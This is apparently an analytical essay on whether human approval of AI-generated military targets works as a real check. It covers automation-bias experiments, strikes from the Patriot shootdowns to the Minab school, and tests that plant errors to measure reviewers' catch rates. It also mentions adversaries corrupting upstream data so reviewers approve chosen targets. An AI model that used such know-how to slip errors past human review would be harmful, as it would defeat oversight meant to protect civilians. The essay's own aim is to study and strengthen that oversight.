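The Australian Army funded an experiment on a decision much closer to the moment of firing. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues cast 81 trainee officers as gunners operating a remote weapon. Each trainee watched twelve videos in which a stranger approached or passed a friendly soldier and produced either a weapon or something harmless. The trainee had to choose, with a mouse click, whether to shoot or hold fire. Some videos had on-screen labels like those that recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong.

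The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the correct decision. The researchers suspected that the videos were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred the footage and tested another group, but the labels still had no significant effect.

That second group contained only 27 people. Each made twelve decisions, split evenly between right labels, wrong labels and no labels, for a total of about 108 decisions per condition. With accuracy around 70% and a sample of that size, a real difference of ten percentage points between right and wrong labels would usually not reach statistical significance. The blurred videos may well have made people rely on the labels somewhat, as many of them believed. When asked after decisions with wrong labels, participants said 45% of the time that the label had affected the decision negatively.

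The experiment also gave participants good reasons to ignore the labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the briefing warned that labels could be wrong. Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake. Each video lasted about 20 seconds, which some found so slow that they felt no urgency.

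Participants could also make a deadly mistake by ignoring the software. In one set of videos, the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera. For the clear footage, the researchers' model gives a 94% chance of a correct decision when a person in military clothing carried a rifle, but only 32% when the same person carried the camera. About two in three participants would therefore have shot someone for holding a camera. According to the model, showing a correct label instead of a wrong one did not improve those odds.

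Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the participants as hesitant to fire. For the clear videos, they report 96% correct decisions for holding fire and 69% for shooting, and take this to mean that people were reluctant to shoot at real threats. The figures make more sense if they mean that 96% of the decisions to hold fire and 69% of the decisions to shoot were right. If half the videos contained a threat, only this second reading is consistent with the overall score of 77.6%. On that reading, nearly a third of the decisions to shoot were aimed at someone harmless.

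Participants remained overwhelmingly confident even when they were wrong. They were more confident with the blurred videos than with the clear ones.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from whether people answer before or after they see the machine's advice. In the aircraft experiments, people answered first, so accepting the machine's advice meant admitting a mistake. At a headquarters, the nomination usually comes first, so the officer has no earlier answer to defend. Talbert's proposal to hide the software's confidence score until an analyst has recorded a judgement would make a headquarters a little more like the experiments.

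The machine's record matters at least as much. Wrong advice was as common as right advice in the aircraft tests, and wrong labels were as common as right ones in the Australian study. Participants who notice an error early will be on guard afterward. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people who have used software for weeks without seeing it fail will accept more of its mistakes. The low rates of automation bias in the military studies may therefore be partly due to the poor quality of the advice.

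Skill helps people resist a machine's advice, but it doesn't fully protect them from its mistakes. In the nine-country survey, participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time when the AI advised them, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong recommendations made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms.

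In targeting, skill helps only if reviewers can see evidence they can apply it to. An officer can use years of experience to judge video of a truck, but can't see whether a risk score built from phone records is right. An officer reviewing such a score is in much the same position as the survey participants who were guessing.

Time pressure probably increases reliance on the machine. People in the nine-country survey switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both cut the viewing time and hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Having three seconds less to look at a drawing is also milder pressure than being told that a launcher is about to fire.

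High stakes could make people rely on software more or less. The Israeli participants became more suspicious of the software as the expected harm to civilians rose, as one would expect from research on algorithm aversion. But Dobos and colleagues also describe moral buffering, an idea drawn from Cummings's work, in which people rely on a machine so they can share the blame with it if something goes wrong. An experiment in which nobody dies gives participants little blame to share, so it can measure the caution that hypothetical high stakes produce but may miss the wish to avoid responsibility.

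Everyone in these studies also knew that researchers were recording their choices. Cadets answered a survey sent by their own course director, and the Israeli personnel took part after extensive press coverage of AI targeting in Gaza. People who know they are being studied are likely to judge more carefully. This may be one reason testimony from Gaza describes much less scrutiny than the Israeli experiment found.

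### What training and explanations changed

There is some direct evidence that training works, but only against one kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone, and trained some of them about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

That result suggests that when targeting software filters what people see, such training won't help an officer notice a rocket launcher the software left out. The West Point study doesn't address this problem, because it measured only commission errors.

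The same experiment suggests that adding a second reviewer may not help. Crews of two were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation had missed, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction that other information contradicted. Two people looking at the same display both seem to be misled by its errors. A second reviewer with separate information, such as an analyst who has seen the video but not the software's label, might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

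In the nine-country survey, participants who had done badly during practice made better use of the algorithm's corrections if they had more general background in AI, with accuracy rising from around 50% to nearly 70%. This is a correlation, so people who know more about AI may just be better at this sort of test.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and concluded that the interface contributes to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots.

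Designers often propose explanations as the remedy, on the theory that people judge a recommendation better when they can see the reasons for it. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced algorithm aversion, bringing approval of AI-sourced strikes into line with approval of strikes proposed by human officers. According to the abstract, they also led to more thoughtful evaluation.

This change in how people viewed the strikes is an improvement if explanations help officers recognise good nominations, because the force then wastes fewer of them. But if explanations make every nomination more persuasive, officers will also approve more of the bad ones. In the Airwars story, a list of the evidence behind Christo's risk score would probably look more convincing than the score alone, even if he were only a baker.

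Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which similarly found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A screen that prompts the officer to consider what else the truck might be carrying, and shows the raw video beside the question, is therefore more promising than one that adds three reasons to believe the label, although the first will be slower.

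### The thousandth approval

All these experiments were too short for participants to become bored. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees made twelve decisions in about 20 minutes. None of the military studies measured how an officer handles the thousandth nomination of a night shift when the earlier ones have given no trouble, a commander is waiting and 40 more nominations are in the queue.

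This is partly because rare errors take many trials to study. Researchers need about 100 wrong nominations to estimate, to within ten percentage points either way, what share of them reviewers reject. If 2% of a system's nominations are wrong, they would have to show people about 5,000 in all, which would take 83 hours at one a minute. The aircraft experiments avoided this problem by making half the advice wrong, so even ten rounds contained several errors. But working with an adviser that is wrong half the time is different from working with one that is rarely wrong, and participants in Australia soon noticed the high error rate.

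Measuring the effect of fatigue is even harder. At one nomination a minute, an officer would see about one wrong nomination in the first hour of a shift and about one in the last hour. The researchers would need more than 80 officers, each working a full night, to compare those two hours with the same precision.

That is a lot of officers for one experiment, but far fewer than the 2,015 people in the Israeli study. Armies already run long targeting exercises and could plant known errors among the target nominations in one of them.

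## What do real operations show about human review?

Until an army tests its reviewers by planting errors in an exercise and publishes the results, most evidence about how they work will come from investigations, leaks and interviews about strikes that killed the wrong people. An investigator starts with the deaths and has to work out whether an officer approved a target without checking it, carefully reviewed bad information, or followed rules that didn't require a check.

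### Two air-defence crews

The Patriot is a US air-defence system whose software detects incoming objects by radar, classifies them and guides missiles to intercept them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people on board. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the software had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

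It is less clear what the crews did. A psychologist who worked with the Patriot from the late 1970s explains in an account published by the think tank CNAS (2017) that it has two modes. In semi-automatic mode the crew has to respond before the system fires, and in automatic mode it fires without them. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) say that the shootdowns are "believed" to have happened in automatic mode. The Board's public summary says only that the operating protocol was "largely automatic", and its full report is classified. But according to the British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the crew had about a minute to decide and chose to fire. If that is right, a human was in the loop for at least one of the two shootdowns.

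Iraq's shorter-range missiles arrived in three or four minutes, so the designers had good reason to automate. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require automatic operation. In 30 days of war, however, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions. The Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two fatal errors in two million observations would be an error rate of one in a million, but the batteries engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five engagements was wrong.

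The crews trusted the software partly because, as the Board found, the Army had trained them to. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that the officers controlling Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had atrophied. Armed Forces Journal calls the main human failing a loss of effective control, meaning that the operators no longer made the final decision on whether to shoot. A spokesman for Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Board's report showed the system had performed as designed. That may be true, but the Board also thought the design was poorly suited to this war.

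An operator who doubted the software would have had little to check it against. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and weak communications could leave a battery almost alone on the battlefield. The 2003 shootdowns are therefore good evidence that an army can teach crews to rely on software too much, but weaker evidence about what an individual operator would have done with a working identification system and a radio.

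The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, but a crew with plenty of control had shot down an airliner 15 years before the Patriot shootdowns. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays the results to the crew. Its captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

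Crew members told Rogers that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The ship's data tapes showed the aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. One sailor had reported a military code, but the tapes contained no such signal from the airliner. The inquiry suspected that the sailor's equipment was still pointed at the airport and had picked up a military aircraft there. The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

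The displays didn't make it easy to see that the aircraft was climbing, though. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive numbers. According to a later thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant naval aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number may have seen a falling altitude.

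Software that warned the crew when they were about to fire on a climbing aircraft with a civilian code might have saved Flight 655, but more operator control would not have.

### Eight hours over Kabul

Lack of time contributed to both air-defence disasters, but people also misidentify targets when they have hours to watch them. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, US drone crews followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. They believed its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing another attack, and fired a missile that killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Ahmadi worked for a US aid organisation, and the supposed explosives in his car were probably containers of water.

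AI is not known to have played any part in the strike. The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Once the crews had a theory, each stop and each loaded container seemed to support it. Video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, and nobody who could stop the strike noticed in time.

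Officers sometimes approve the wrong target with no software involved, so a wrong approval that follows a software nomination doesn't show that the software caused it. If software had proposed the Toyota, and the same officers had then watched it for eight hours and approved the strike, critics would very likely have cited the case as automation bias. To blame the software, an investigator needs evidence that reviewers checked less, or saw less, than they would have without it.

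### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known evidence from real operations comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described two Israeli systems in *+972 Magazine*. Lavender identifies people as suspected militants, and the Gospel recommends places to attack. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers with firsthand involvement, according to The Washington Times (2024).

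Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many chosen characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list held as many as 37,000 of them at one point, according to Fortune (2024). Abraham wrote in the passage excerpted by Longreads (2024) that early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen somebody or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male.

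At that speed one person could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

The officers said they knew that Lavender was only 90% accurate. The figure presumably means that nine in ten people on the list had links to an armed group. It can't mean that the software classified 90% of all residents correctly, because Gaza has more than two million people and a 10% error rate would produce over 200,000 errors. Even if Lavender had missed every real militant, most of those errors would be civilians wrongly marked, far more than the 37,000 people on the list.

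On the first reading, the list at its longest included about 3,700 people by mistake. Checking that a target is male removes only the women. Suppose every real militant was a man and one in ten of the wrongly listed people was a woman. The check would then remove 370 people and leave 3,330 wrongly listed, raising the list's accuracy from 90% to 90.9%. Even if half of the wrongly listed people were women, accuracy would rise only to 94.7%. Reviewers can't identify an innocent man this way, so spending longer on the check would make little difference.

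The Israeli military disputes the account. It told the *Guardian* in a statement that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each proposed target independently. On paper, an analyst reviews the recommendation and a commander approves the attack, so the process includes two human decisions.

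These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes the Gospel as an information aggregator that connects a person of interest with a place, which in Gaza would probably be the family home. The article argues that the systems could have been a useful starting point, much like a specialised search engine, if the military had employed enough analysts to investigate every such place and each of the 37,000 people. Lavender may well be a database, as the military says, but it would still work as a target list if officers acted on its entries without investigating them. The military's description of the software doesn't establish whether officers did so.

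The 20 seconds may also understate the human attention each target received, because the officer was describing only time spent personally. Colleagues may have examined the same person earlier, or estimated the harm to neighbours afterwards. But an officer who thought colleagues had already checked the target properly would have little reason to call the job a rubber stamp. The number comes from one source describing one period of the war, and *Fortune* could not verify any of the officers' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the Israeli military opens its systems to them, but that the evidence suggests more concern with speed than accuracy.

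The officers said that they knew the error rate and that their superiors had told them they did not need to look for the errors. Their account describes a different main problem from the one Human Rights Watch warns about in *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm*, which is that operators often trust digital tools too much. *The Washington Times* also relays Abraham's report that the army authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in pursuit of a single target it considered a senior Hamas official. If the officers' testimony is true, commanders had made the review nominal, and training officers about automation bias would not have changed that.

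Shereshevsky, whose experiment found no automation bias among Israeli personnel, thinks the number of lawful targets software can produce is a greater danger than rubber-stamping. In his hypothetical example, a human-led process finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, more than 180 times as many. Armies have never been required to attack every lawful target, and one reason they didn't was that they couldn't find them all.

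That concern applies especially to the Gospel, because even perfect review of each building would not reduce the number of lawful targets on the list. But Shereshevsky does not settle whether an army fighting such a bitter urban war would have destroyed much less without the software, or would have kept striking as many targets as its analysts could find.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Testimony about individual reviewers is rare, so researchers have also looked for the software's effect in casualty figures. Katrina Manson reports that Maven's vision software reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation Airwars published with *The Intercept*, compares the two years before that date with the two years after, using Airwars' records of alleged US strikes and reported civilian harm.

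Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79.

Most of the extra deaths came from the extra strikes. At the earlier average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect an increase from 0.39 to 0.52 deaths per strike. The share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries also rose, from roughly one in seven to more than one in five. With so few strikes, though, a difference of about that size would occur by chance about one time in four if the underlying risk had not changed.

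Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules on strikes. His administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

The timing suggests that policy explains the first jump in strikes better than software does. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). But strikes had already surged from April 2017, after Trump's declaration. Amnesty International counted 34 between the declaration and the end of that year, a pace of about 45 a year, so the pace hardly changed in 2018, Maven's first full year. It rose in early 2019, when Africa Command carried out 28 strikes by mid-March. Maven and orders to strike more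 often could each have contributed to that increase.

It is also unclear how far the rules loosened in practice. General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded US forces in Africa, told journalists in April 2017 that strikes would still require near-certainty that no civilians would be harmed, according to Informed Comment (2018). Either his officers applied that standard less strictly as strikes multiplied, or they applied it as before and something else made each strike more dangerous to civilians.

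The number of civilian deaths is disputed. *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (The Intercept, 2020) reported that Airwars estimated 71 to 139 civilians had been killed since 2007, while Africa Command acknowledged two. Africa Command said that al-Shabaab, the armed group it was fighting, coerced some residents into making false claims. Airwars' own count has also changed. The two periods in its new analysis add up to at least 104 deaths in four years, more than the minimum of 71 it gave in 2020 for the whole period since 2007. Airwars may have found more evidence or included more alleged strikes. Either could change the comparison between the two periods if it affected one more than the other.

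To isolate Maven's effect, a researcher would have to know which strikes used it and compare them with others carried out under the same rules at about the same time. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and Shabibi says that significant conclusions about AI's role are close to impossible without that information. His statement that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm is fair, but the same data can't show that it increased harm or how carefully anyone reviewed a nomination.

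A better-documented strike elsewhere took place in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near Barisha in Syria. Most surveillance focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

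Maven correctly detected a vehicle. Nothing in Shabibi's account suggests that it labelled the people inside as enemies, so the commander seems to have made that judgement. Shabibi does not say how long the commander had or what else was on the screen. Without Maven, the commander might never have known that the vehicle was there. If Barakat is telling the truth, better detection led to a deadly mistake by giving a person under pressure one more thing to judge.

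### The school at Minab

The commander at Barisha had to judge a moving vehicle during a raid, whereas the target at Minab, in southern Iran, was a building that the US military had been able to look at for years.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an Iranian elementary school. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Much of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

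The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US records still classified it as a military facility. By 2017, it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. One US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification went into Maven with the other candidate targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

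NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a *New York Times* report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. An image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so the imagery may have been older than reported, or it may have shown a building that nobody recognised as a school. Either way, it was far older than the 2015 US instruction on collateral damage estimates allowed, so the military had long understood the danger of old pictures.

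The first official explanation was bad data. By March, people briefed on a preliminary inquiry were saying that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, also identifies the basic problem as an intelligence record that was not updated after the site changed. Software did not create that error, and analysts using paper maps and the same database could have made it too.

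Officials involved in the fuller investigation added that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven. The staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not say why. This is an omission error like those in the flight-simulator experiments, except that Maven may not have had a function for flagging such problems.

Palantir denies that it is responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, the Los Angeles Times reports. Maven may well have done everything the contract required, but the denial doesn't address the officials' criticism, which concerns what the staff believed the software would do. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has already caught some anomalies, according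 to a person familiar with the work, so software can detect at least some errors of this kind when it is designed to.

The military had also removed people who might have asked about the building. The Biden administration had built up the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams after the Kabul strike, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab target. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials don't know whether one would have exposed the mistake.

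Speed made all this worse. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. With Maven, much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes instead of hours. The United States chose when to start the war and the building was a fixed target, so US forces didn't have to hurry the way an air-defence crew does when a missile is coming. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from having to respond to an attack.

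Two other explanations are weaker. President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame, which conflicts with what the Pentagon's investigators reportedly found. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quotes an Iranian-American journalist who said that the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard sailors and that its location was an example of using civilians as shields. The location may explain how the school ended up in the wrong file, but it would not have made the building a lawful target.

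A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding isn't binding, and the Pentagon has declined to comment on it.

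The Pentagon's own report has been nearly complete for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. *Newsweek* reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. The public therefore doesn't know who approved the school as a target, how long that person looked at it, or whether the screen showed the imagery's old date.

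### Which failures were failures of review?

Only the Patriot shootdowns and Lavender provide substantial evidence of uncritical approval. The Patriot evidence is official but contains little about individual operators. The Lavender evidence covers individual reviewers, but it is anonymous and disputed.

| Case | Time people had | Best-supported explanation | Did people approve uncritically? |
|---|---|---|---|
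| Patriot, 2003 | About a minute for the Tornado | Wrong classification; crews trained to trust it; failed identification equipment | Probably, if the crews had a real choice |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Under four minutes | Crew misread largely correct data under stress | No; they contradicted the data |
| Kabul, 2021 | About eight hours | Confirmation bias and poor communication | No software is known to have been involved |
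| Lavender, 2023–24 | About 20 seconds, by one account | Rules that did not require a real check | Yes, if the officers' accounts are true |
| Somalia, 2017–19 | Unknown | More strikes, after a change of policy | Cannot tell |
| Barisha, 2019 | Unknown | Disputed judgement about a vehicle that Maven detected | Cannot tell |
| Minab, 2026 | Preparation cut to minutes | Outdated record, rushed planning and missing checks | Partly, according to unnamed officials |

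Minab is mainly a case of bad data, but one purpose of review is to catch bad data, and the evidence was in satellite images that anyone could buy. An operator in a Patriot battery had no comparable way to recheck a target. The school case is therefore stronger evidence of a failed check than the age of the database alone would suggest, although nobody has shown that a particular officer simply accepted Maven's recommendation.

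These cases are also a biased sample. If a reviewer in Tampa had noticed a playground on a satellite image and rejected the target, there would have been no deaths, no inquiry and probably no news report. Central Command's staff may have removed 50 wrong targets from the list for 28 February, or none, and the public record would look the same. None of these cases gives the catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject. The military could estimate it by recording every rejected nomination and the reason, and by checking afterwards how many of the approved ones were wrong.

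## When does human approval stop being a check?

A human reviewer makes a list of targets more accurate only by rejecting wrong nominations more often than right ones. An army could measure both rejection rates to find out whether its approvals are a check or a formality. The usual assurance that a human is in the loop doesn't show which they are, because the phrase applies whether or not the person is paying attention, as DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, points out in *The End of the Loop*.

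### What a reviewer changes

Suppose a share e of nominations is wrong. Let s be the reviewer's catch rate, and let r be the share of right nominations that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The wrong share of the approved targets is then

e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − r)].

The table applies this to 1,000 nominations, with invented rates.

| Reviewer | Wrong nominations | Catch rate (s) | Right ones rejected (r) | Approved | Wrong among approved |
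|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 80% | 5% | 875 | 20 (2.3%) |
| Hasty | 100 | 10% | 1% | 981 | 90 (9.2%) |
| Random | 100 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 875 | About 88 (10%) |
| Careful, with better software | 10 | 80% | 1% | 982 | 2 (0.2%) |

The careful reviewer removes most of the errors, and the hasty one removes hardly any. The random reviewer rejects one nomination in eight without looking. This changes the targets the force strikes, but 10% of them are still wrong. The wrong share stays the same whenever s equals r, and it rises if r is higher than s.

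A high approval rate therefore isn't enough to tell whether a reviewer is careful. The hasty reviewer approves 98.1% of nominations, and the careful one with better software approves 98.2%. The artillery officer who described accepting one Maven nomination after another could have been either. A low approval rate is no more informative, since the random reviewer and the careful one in the first row both approve 87.5%.

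Some readiness to approve is also rational. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person who wants the best results should accept a target more readily once a system has flagged it, because the flag is evidence. An officer who was as doubtful about a flagged truck as about any other truck would be ignoring that evidence.

Commanders can tell reviewers to be stricter, but this involves the same trade-off as moving the software's confidence threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies signal detection theory to people working with automated aids. The theory separates strictness from sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong nominations from right ones. Under its standard assumptions, if the hasty reviewer became strict enough to reject 20% of right nominations, the catch rate would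 rise to about 58% and the wrong share would fall to 5.5%. The force would then lose 180 valid targets, four times as many as with the careful reviewer, who also gets better results.

A reviewer can also be too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that review recommendations, describes an overseer that catches 99% of errors but also rejects 58% of correct recommendations. At those rates, a reviewer would approve 379 of the first row's 1,000 nominations, only one of them wrong. Commanders who lost more than half of their valid targets would probably soon look for a way around the reviewer.

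### Four conditions for a working review

To catch a high share of invalid targets without rejecting many valid ones, a reviewer mainly needs some information from outside the software, time to use it, authority to refuse without penalty, and the power to stop the strike by refusing.

**Information.** If an officer's only evidence about the covered truck is a label and a score, the officer can't tell a wrong label from a right one, and s will equal r no matter how conscientious the officer is. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) asked whether a person in this position should be responsible for the resulting harm. They used information theory to measure how much a person contributes to outcomes and applied the measure to weapon decisions. The person's contribution was often low even when the person performed major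 functions.

DiNapoli objects that people can control a machine without repeating its work, just as a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument. That is true, but a conductor can hear a wrong note. An officer also needs a way to notice errors, such as the raw video, a fresh satellite image or a call to an observer near the road. A second screen that draws on the same old database isn't enough, because it would repeat the database's errors.

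Independent information also protects against deception. Küsters and Conradie (2026) warn in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that an enemy who knows a person must approve each target could corrupt the data earlier in the process, so that the person approves what the enemy wants. It also helps if people form their view separately from the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements makes decisions more accurate.

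*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent from induced shortages of time. The shortage is inherent in a nuclear attack, because a missile usually arrives within 30 minutes of launch and no policy can lengthen its flight. AI could detect the launch sooner, but officers might spend the minutes saved checking the AI's warning. In Gaza, the shortage appears to have been induced, as sources cited in the paper describe pressure from superiors to keep up with the software.

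The number of reviewers needed to relieve that kind of pressure is easy to estimate. At ten minutes each, 1,000 nominations a day take about 167 person-hours, which requires 28 reviewers if each can manage six hours of careful checking in a shift. At 20 seconds each, the pace one Israeli officer described, one person can review all 1,000 in 5.6 hours. Giving ten minutes to each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list at its longest would have occupied 30 reviewers for about five weeks, which is a lot of work but feasible for a large army.

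The US Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour looks harder to reconcile with careful review. Even if all 20 people in a cell did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Some decisions would be easy refusals, leaving a little more time for the rest.

Küsters and Conradie suggest a minimum review period, during which nobody can act on a nomination. A minimum of ten minutes, for example, would rule out approvals in 20 seconds, but a nomination could sit unread for that time. The queue will also grow if the army doesn't add reviewers. Even a long review doesn't guarantee a correct decision, since the crews over Kabul made their mistake after eight hours.

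Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a target without being penalized. One of the Israeli sources said superiors judged the targeting staff by how many targets they generated, so every refusal would have lowered their count. Amoroso and colleagues describe another deterrent, which is that an officer who overrides the software is personally blamed if the decision turns out badly.

Paperwork can also weaken human approval as a check. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that people may let a bad output stand if overriding it means filing a report. An army could require the same short explanation for approving as for refusing. It shouldn't reward refusals either, because a reviewer who decided at random would also earn the reward.

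Human approval is a check only if a refusal stops the strike. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The fault may be harder to see at a headquarters, where a rejected nomination may return the next day under a new number or go to a second officer. Suppose a wrong nomination needs only one approval and can go to three reviewers in turn, each of whom would independently catch it 80% of the time. The chance that all three reject it is 0.8³, or 51%, compared with 80% for a single reviewer.

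Even when all four conditions are met, a reviewer may be too tired or indifferent to check properly. Sterz and colleagues therefore say effective oversight requires self-control and an intention to do the job properly, as well as knowledge and the power to intervene. An army can arrange the four conditions in advance, but it still has to test whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

### Planting errors

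The most direct test is to add nominations that the testers know are wrong and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, with software that occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag.

The test can be small. If reviewers catch all 29 planted errors, the result supports a catch rate above 90% with 95% confidence, because a true rate of 90% or lower would produce it at most 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). If they miss one, the army needs 45 catches out of 46 for the same conclusion. Supporting a rate above 99% takes 299 catches out of 299. A nominal review is much easier to detect, since the hasty reviewer would catch only about three of the 29.

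Planted errors should be rare, because the Australian trainees became suspicious of their software once they spotted a mistake. At one planted error per 100 nominations, planting 29 errors would take 2,900 nominations, or about three days at 1,000 nominations a day.

The testers also need nominations they know are right. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. *Beyond Accuracy* also records whether the overseer's stated reason names the actual fault. An officer who rejects the furniture truck because the road is too busy prevents a wrong strike without noticing that the truck is carrying furniture.

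Test results depend heavily on which errors the testers choose. Reviewers who catch 29 buses labelled as tanks may still fail to notice a seven-year-old database record or a clinic left off the map, so each kind of error needs its own trial. If nobody catches a certain kind, the testers should check whether the file contained any evidence of it, because without that evidence the reviewers lacked the information to catch the error.

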